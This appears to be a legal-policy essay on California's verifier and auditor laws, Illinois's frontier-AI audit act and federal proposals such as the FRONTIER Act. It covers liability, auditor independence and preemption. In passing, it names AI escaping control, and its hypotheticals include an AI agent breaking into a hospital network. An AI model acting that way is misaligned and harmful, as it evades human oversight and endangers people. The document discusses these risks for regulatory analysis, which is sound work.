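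Business groups opposed the bill too, even though it would have protected many of their members. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. It also objected that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care" and kept industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to build on the work of ISO and other established standards bodies. Supporters included academics and civil society experts who thought traditional agencies could not keep up with AI.

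Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one certifier.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care that would apply only to developers. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to none. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome the presumption by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

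The presumption would probably have given developers little protection. Suppose a certified warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand, and an expert testifies that the manufacturer never tested it around crouching people. That testimony might be enough to remove the presumption, and the worker would have needed it anyway to prove negligence. The presumption would have mattered mainly against claimants with almost no evidence.

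Under the January 2026 version, a new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called IVOs. This version had no presumption, so a certificate would have no special effect in court. TechNet complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives". The criticism was fair, because legal protection had been the main reason for a developer to pay for certification. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

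By June the commission's main job was to publish two kinds of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would help auditors check whether a system met California law, and an "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The bill would not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". In July McNerney agreed to add that an audit under one of these standards would be relevant in an injury case but not conclusive.

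In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list the Consumer Attorneys among the bill's opponents, which suggests that the liability protection had been their main objection. AI safety and consumer groups now supported the bill, some only if it was changed. The Chamber still opposed it unless McNerney amended it, arguing that a seven-person commission could not judge standards for industries as different as health care and transport. TechNet warned that companies would face conflicting "best practices" in different states.

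On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and both kinds of standards from the bill. In its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill. The alliance thought California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before approving verifiers. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the final text with no votes against.

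| Version | Who would approve verifiers | Effect in an injury case |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care until it sees contrary evidence |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special effect |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself |
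| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The same, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### The law that Newsom signed

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the senator's office. The state's Government Operations Agency then has a year to write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for choosing them and the procedures for suspending them. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to sell AI in California.

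The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), kept the June provision that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability. It also makes an audit carried out under a standard "identified" through the law's procedures relevant but "not conclusive" evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI.

This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts were already doing in 2025. It may still make some difference in strict liability cases, where California's Supreme Court has allowed evidence of industry custom only for limited purposes. A manufacturer can now cite a statute that makes its audit relevant in any case about harm from AI. The statute also helps an injured person whose lawyer finds an unfavorable audit, because it applies whether or not the system passed. If an audit found that the warehouse robot often missed crouching workers and the manufacturer sold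 it anyway, the worker would want the jury to see the report.

The Business Software Alliance feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case someone sued them. It wanted the law to say that skipping an audit could not, on its own, establish negligence. A court would probably reach that conclusion anyway, because the law expressly makes audits voluntary. But a worker's lawyer can still ask the jury why a company that sells dangerous machines never had anyone check them, which puts pressure on companies to buy audits.

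### The register of auditors

The companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law on the same day. It requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. In 2025 the agency expected an earlier version to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

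A registered auditor must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. In its report, the auditor must give the results, suggest corrections where appropriate and disclose what it could not examine. It must keep its evidence for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these duties by following their own profession's standards.

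A covered AI audit examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, so it is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than to a test of how a robot behaves. Under SB 813, IVOs are supposed to be experts in assessing the risks of AI systems themselves, which is more useful to someone worried about injuries. But the two laws fit together awkwardly because SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but another clause provides that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law. The agency will have to decide whether an organisation that only tests models can qualify.

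Demand for these audits is also uncertain. When the Assembly committee analysed SB 813 in July, California had never enacted a law requiring independent audits of AI, although bills on companion chatbots would have done so.

### Who pays the verifier

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. The IVO must also remain free of the company's control. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from judging their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not.

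These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but verifiers still want to be hired again, and a company that finds its verifier too strict can hire another. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that competition for clients could lead certifiers to lower their standards in "a race to the bottom".

A company that shops around for verifiers can get an undeserved pass even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a chatbot has a serious fault that each verifier has a 20% chance of missing. If the company hires five verifiers whose errors are independent and publishes only the best result, its chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The true figure would probably be lower, because verifiers that use similar tests tend to miss the same faults. Customers who see one favourable report cannot tell how many others the company commissioned.

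California's laws do little to reveal this. An auditor gives its report to the company, and neither law requires the company to publish it or mention earlier failures. Each IVO must report to the state each year on its methods, funding and governance. The 2025 bill would also have required combined results of certification assessments, which might have shown that one certifier was passing nearly every system it assessed. It would also have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation after a system it had certified caused significant harm. Under the final law, the grounds that the agency must consider for suspending an IVO don't include harm, but they do include conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence.

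A simple remedy would be to require IVOs to register each assessment before it begins and report the result afterwards, even if the client dislikes it. The state could also assign verifiers to companies. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed public funding or a pooled fund for evaluators, so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. Companies would presumably still pay into a pooled fund, but they could not punish a strict verifier by cancelling its contract.

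Developers have less reason to shop for a lenient verifier now that the liability protection has been removed. Under the original bill, a lenient certificate could have protected a developer from paying damages for a fatal accident. Now it is only evidence, which the claimant's lawyer can attack. The change also makes an honest certificate less valuable.

### Standards that nobody formally adopted

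California agencies normally have to publish proposed rules, take public comments and respond to them before the rules become binding. AB 1405 requires any regulations on auditors to go through this process, but SB 813 does not mention it. The process probably still applies to the criteria for choosing IVOs, because those criteria are general rules and the law does not exempt them.

The status of the "identified" standards is much less clear. The agency must convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, to advise on which standards to identify. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill did not specify who makes the final choice, by what procedure, or how a court should tell whether a standard applies to a particular accident. If a working group's report recommended a private test for robots, a manufacturer that passed would argue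 that the state had identified the test as a standard, and an injured worker could reply that the agency never adopted it.

A standard can become binding in practice without anyone adopting it as a rule. Insurers may ask for an audit against it, large customers may write it into their contracts, and a jury may wonder why a company ignored it. The Chamber raised this concern about the June version, which would have had a commission publish standards that might work as "de facto regulatory benchmarks". The objection is weaker now that the state will not write the standards. Private standards already influence American courts without public consultation, and the words "not conclusive" leave a court free to decide that a standard is poor. But the agency could avoid much litigation by publishing a list of identified standards after taking comments on it.

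Elsewhere, Virginia has a law to study independent verification, which seems sensible because few experienced verifiers exist. In its letter opposing the June version, TechNet also mentioned an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. If these states approve verifiers under different criteria, companies might be able to choose a lenient one.

### When an injured person can sue the verifier

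SB 813 and AB 1405 neither protect verifiers from injury claims nor create new claims against them, so the ordinary law applies. In the leading California case, a woman bought shoes in March 1966 that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal of approval. She wore them the same day, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. She sued the magazine's publisher, Hearst, alleging that it had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The trial court dismissed her claims against Hearst.

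In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed Hanberry to pursue a claim for negligent misrepresentation against Hearst over shoes that carried its seal. The court reasoned that the seal implied Hearst had taken reasonable steps to examine the shoes independently and with some expertise. Hearst had "loaned its reputation" to sell the shoes, for its own profit, and could foresee that shoppers would rely on the seal, so it owed them ordinary care even without a contract. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court held that someone who claims special knowledge of a product can be liable for a careless opinion. The seal's promise of a refund or replacement did not limit Hearst's liability for injuries.

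The court rejected strict liability, reasoning that Hearst had at most claimed to have tested samples and so should not have to pay for one pair that left the factory faulty. This reasoning fits software less well, because every copy of a version is identical. But the court also wanted to confine strict liability to companies that make or supply products, and a verifier does neither. An injured person would therefore have to show that the verifier was careless, much as victims of faulty medical devices must in the EU after *Schmitt*.

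*Hanberry* decided only that the woman could bring her claim, not that Hearst had been careless. Later courts have kept the rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal described *Hanberry* as the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine, and upheld the dismissal of the case before it.

In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc* (2021), a shopper had paid extra for chicken with an "American Humane Certified" label and alleged that the birds were treated no better than others. The California Court of Appeal held that she could not use *Hanberry* against the certifier because she had suffered no physical injury. The law firm Severson notes that a second kind of claim covers false information given for business purposes, but only the people the certifier intended the information for can bring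 it.

Suppose a woman in California buys a household robot because it carries an IVO's mark, and it breaks her wrist while she is kneeling on the floor. If the IVO never tested the robot around people on the floor, she has a reasonable claim under *Hanberry*. She would have to prove that a careful verifier would have run that test and that she relied on the mark. If the manufacturer had changed the software since the assessment, the IVO would reply that it had approved a different version.

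A worker injured by a warehouse robot has a harder case, because his employer chose the robot and he may never have seen a certificate. But the legal rule quoted in *Hanberry* also covers third parties whom the certifier should expect to be endangered when someone else relies on its information. The worker could argue that his employer relied on the certificate when buying the robot, and that the certifier should have expected this to put workers at risk.

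An applicant rejected by biased hiring software would probably have no claim against the verifier, because she was not physically injured and the verifier wrote its report for someone else.

A *Hanberry* claim also depends on what the auditor certified. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a weak basis for one, because the auditor has checked only the company's procedures and has not endorsed its robot. A covered AI audit is a weak basis too, particularly if the report lists what the auditor left out. But a consumer who sees only a badge on the box could reasonably think the audit covered more than it did, so a verifier that lets a manufacturer use its badge that way takes a larger legal risk.

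The risk of such claims gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which partly offsets their wish to please clients. But neither law requires an IVO to carry liability insurance, so a small verifier that approved a popular and dangerous product might be unable to compensate people injured by the product.

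## Illinois's audit requirement and the federal proposals

California's law on independent verification makes audits voluntary for AI companies. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American law to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside safety auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor will check each company against the company's own safety framework, and AI has few auditing standards. Members of Congress and one AI company have drafted federal proposals that cover the same developers, and several would override the Illinois law.

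### What the auditor reports

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the audit on large frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

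From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its models from theft and how it manages models it uses only internally. It must also describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This gives standards only a weak legal effect, because the company must explain how it uses them but doesn't have to follow any particular one.

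The auditor's report must contain:

- a finding on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
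- any conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them;
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. The company keeps the full report for as long as it offers a model, plus five years. The attorney general may therefore have to open an investigation or file a lawsuit to see the most important passages.

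Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. If a company skips the audit, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework, the maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A thorough audit could cost more than the first fine for skipping it, so the law probably relies on publicity at least as much as on penalties.

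The Act gives injured people no new claim, but it preserves their rights under other laws. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, and patients die when equipment fails. If their families sue for negligence, the developer can offer a clean audit report as evidence of care. The families could reply that the auditor checked only whether the developer had followed its framework, and that the framework did not cover attacks of this kind.

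An audit report finding that a developer broke its framework could help the families more than a broken company policy normally would, because Illinois now requires large developers by statute to comply with their own frameworks. Illinois courts treat the violation of a safety statute as prima facie evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. A developer that skipped a test it promised in its framework may therefore have violated a safety statute.

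### Auditing a company against its own framework

Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" means the professional standards for auditing financial statements, which cover how to plan the work, gather evidence, stay independent and report. Accountants also have standards for checking other claims, such as a company's reported carbon emissions. None of these standards covers how to judge whether a company's test of an AI model's biological weapons knowledge was good enough.

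NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Illinois legislators that companies could not possibly comply, because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for frontier safety audits. That seems exaggerated, since an auditor can already check whether the company ran the tests it committed to in its framework, whether the results arrived before the release decision, and whether the person responsible could have stopped the release. The objection is much stronger when applied to judging whether the tests were adequate, but the Illinois audit mostly doesn't cover that.

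Finding auditors will be difficult. The law does not require them to be licensed, but they must have "demonstrated competence" and experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, expects companies to be able to use the Big Four accounting firms. He also mentioned smaller research groups such as METR, Transluce and Averi, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

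Wisor complained that AI companies currently "grade their own homework". Under the Illinois law, outside auditors will assess the companies against criteria that the companies still set themselves.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to have "appropriate safeguards" before it releases a model that could help make biological weapons, while another promises that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests will get past its filters. The first developer can pass its audit by showing that it had some safeguards and considered them appropriate. The second fails if testers get through twice in 1,000 attempts, even though its model may be much safer. The second developer therefore has a legal reason to make its framework vaguer.

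Accounting standards for checking non-financial claims offer a partial remedy. They require criteria that are relevant, complete, objective and measurable, so an accountant who follows them should refuse to give an opinion on a promise as vague as the first developer's. The Illinois law does not clearly require this, and it gives no official the power to reject a framework for being too lax. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, the AI Office can object to a weak framework.

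### How much the auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how rigorous an audit is. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they verify a company's claims continuously, with methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage heads Averi, so he has an interest in such audits becoming common, but the scale is useful because two reports of "substantial compliance" may be based on very different evidence.

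How well an auditor can check the promise about dangerous requests depends on the auditor's access. An auditor who reads only the company's test report learns what the company says it found. With the raw logs, the auditor can check whether the report omits failed tests. An auditor who can test the model directly would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Only an auditor with continuing access would notice if the company weakened the filter a month later.

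Illinois does not choose among these. The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't expressly mention staff interviews or direct access to models, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue that the audit is impossible without it. Unless auditors insist on more, most of the first reports will probably be near the bottom of Brundage's scale.

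### California, New York and the federal equivalence rule

Most of the Illinois law follows two earlier laws, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which also require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Both make companies describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither requires an audit. The table draws on comparisons by Latham & Watkins and in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

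| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
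| Can following a federal standard count? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only if it also requires outside audits |

The last row could matter a great deal if Congress or a federal agency sets its own rules. Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document complies with the Illinois Act to the extent that it does so. If the developer then violates the document, it also violates the Act, so it could face a state penalty even if the federal document carries none.

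However, the audit condition excludes most federal measures so far. The NIST framework does not require audits. President Trump's June 2026 executive order created a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins notes that the review is voluntary.

None of the three laws gives the public a clear right to sue for violations. Illinois and New York expressly bar such suits. Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law has no express bar, although only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under it. The firm also notes that the California law lets employees sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting dangers.

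### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have had the federal government license IVOs, the independent verifiers that California plans to approve, and required large developers to hire them (DLA Piper, 2026). In July the two sponsors developed the draft's rules on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

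Four more proposals followed in the autumn:

- In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a duty of care for developers.
- In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.
- Also in October, a House Democrat released a draft on injury claims.
- On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act.

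None of the federal proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act has advanced furthest because its sponsors have introduced it as a bill, but it does not appear to have had a committee vote. Sponsors still pursuing any of these proposals in January will have to introduce them in the new Congress.

| Proposal | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audits, plus licensed IVOs for the very largest developers | Temporary orders from the Commerce Secretary | Blocked on transparency, audits and incident reports |
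| Senate negotiators | Undecided | Government could block a release; developer could go to court | Overridden |
| Anthropic | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government would have to persuade a court first | Some overridden |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside review of companies' work | Emergency power over dangerous models | Kept, and states may go further |

The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement copies Illinois's, in places word for word, including most of the list of what the audit report must contain. It gives auditors access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials, which removes one of the main doubts about the Illinois text. But auditors still assess the company against its own framework.

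The bill therefore adds a second check for "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each must hire a licensed IVO to report at least every six months on whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials can see the unredacted version on request. An IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a much stronger reason to be strict than California's law does, although the developer still chooses and pays its IVO.

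The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the Hand formula for negligence but could be far more lenient. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. Read literally, the bill would treat the model's safeguards as adequate even if adding a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk. The Hand formula would require that safeguard because it would reduce expected losses by $5 billion. The Commerce Department could close this gap when it writes the minimum requirements for frameworks.

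Anthropic's draft is less demanding. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an evaluator would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the company and its models, and the company could pay the evaluator as long as this did not affect its independence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported in October 2026 that evaluators would not need a licence.

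*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate negotiations involving the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

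The negotiators had published no text by September, so it was unclear whether an injured person could rely on the duty. If only the government could enforce it, the duty would resemble Colorado's repealed duty of reasonable care. If courts could apply it in injury cases, following a recognised standard would become an important part of the defence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

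Anthropic's draft would make the government prove its case in court before it could stop a model, which better protects developers against a mistaken or political order. But a court may need weeks to understand the evidence, and by then a dangerous model could have spread. The FRONTIER Act seems the better compromise for a real emergency because it lets the government act first but makes its orders expire.

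The October draft from the House Democrat is the only one of the five mainly about compensation. The draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The FRONTIER Act would preserve "generally applicable laws", which should include negligence and product liability. A developer might still argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a particular claim conflicts with the purpose of a federal rule. That argument would be strongest if the injured person claimed that the developer should have used a safeguard the Commerce Department had deliberately chosen not to require.

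The same bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed it. Under *Hanberry*, a shopper who relied on a carelessly issued seal of approval could sue the issuer, but carelessness alone would not make an IVO liable for a catastrophe. The sponsors may fear that no one would verify frontier models if a single mistake could bankrupt the verifier. Even so, compulsory insurance or a cap on damages would have left victims with some compensation.

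### Should federal law replace the state laws?

The case for a single federal law is that developers usually offer the same model across the country. If states adopt different tests, a company has to satisfy all of them, and the strictest state in effect sets the rule for everyone. Many of the risks also concern national security, where federal officials have expertise and classified information that states lack. The FRONTIER Act would also do more than any of the three state laws, because it would have outsiders judge whether safeguards are adequate and let the government stop a model. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves detailed technical standards to the IVOs.

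However, the burden of different state laws is still small. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with California's and New York's laws to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed using the states' common approach as the basis for a national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that the burden will stay small only if later states copy the first three.

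Opponents fear that Congress will replace working laws with weaker ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act partly answers both criticisms by blocking a narrower set of state rules. State attorneys general could also choose to help enforce it.

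In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want one, and Jacobs described their plan as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The audit requirement is the best evidence for letting states continue to pass AI laws. Illinois legislators added it to a template borrowed from California and New York, and within weeks the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had copied it into a federal bill. If Congress had blocked new state laws a year earlier, the sponsors would have had no such text to copy. Pritzker made a related argument when he signed the law, saying that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to act (Daily Herald).

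A reasonable compromise would displace state rules only where a federal rule on the same subject is already in force. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties would start a year after it became law, and its IVO assessments would start up to a year after the government licensed the first available IVO. If the bill blocked state laws immediately, California's developers could stop following SB 53 before any federal duty had replaced it.
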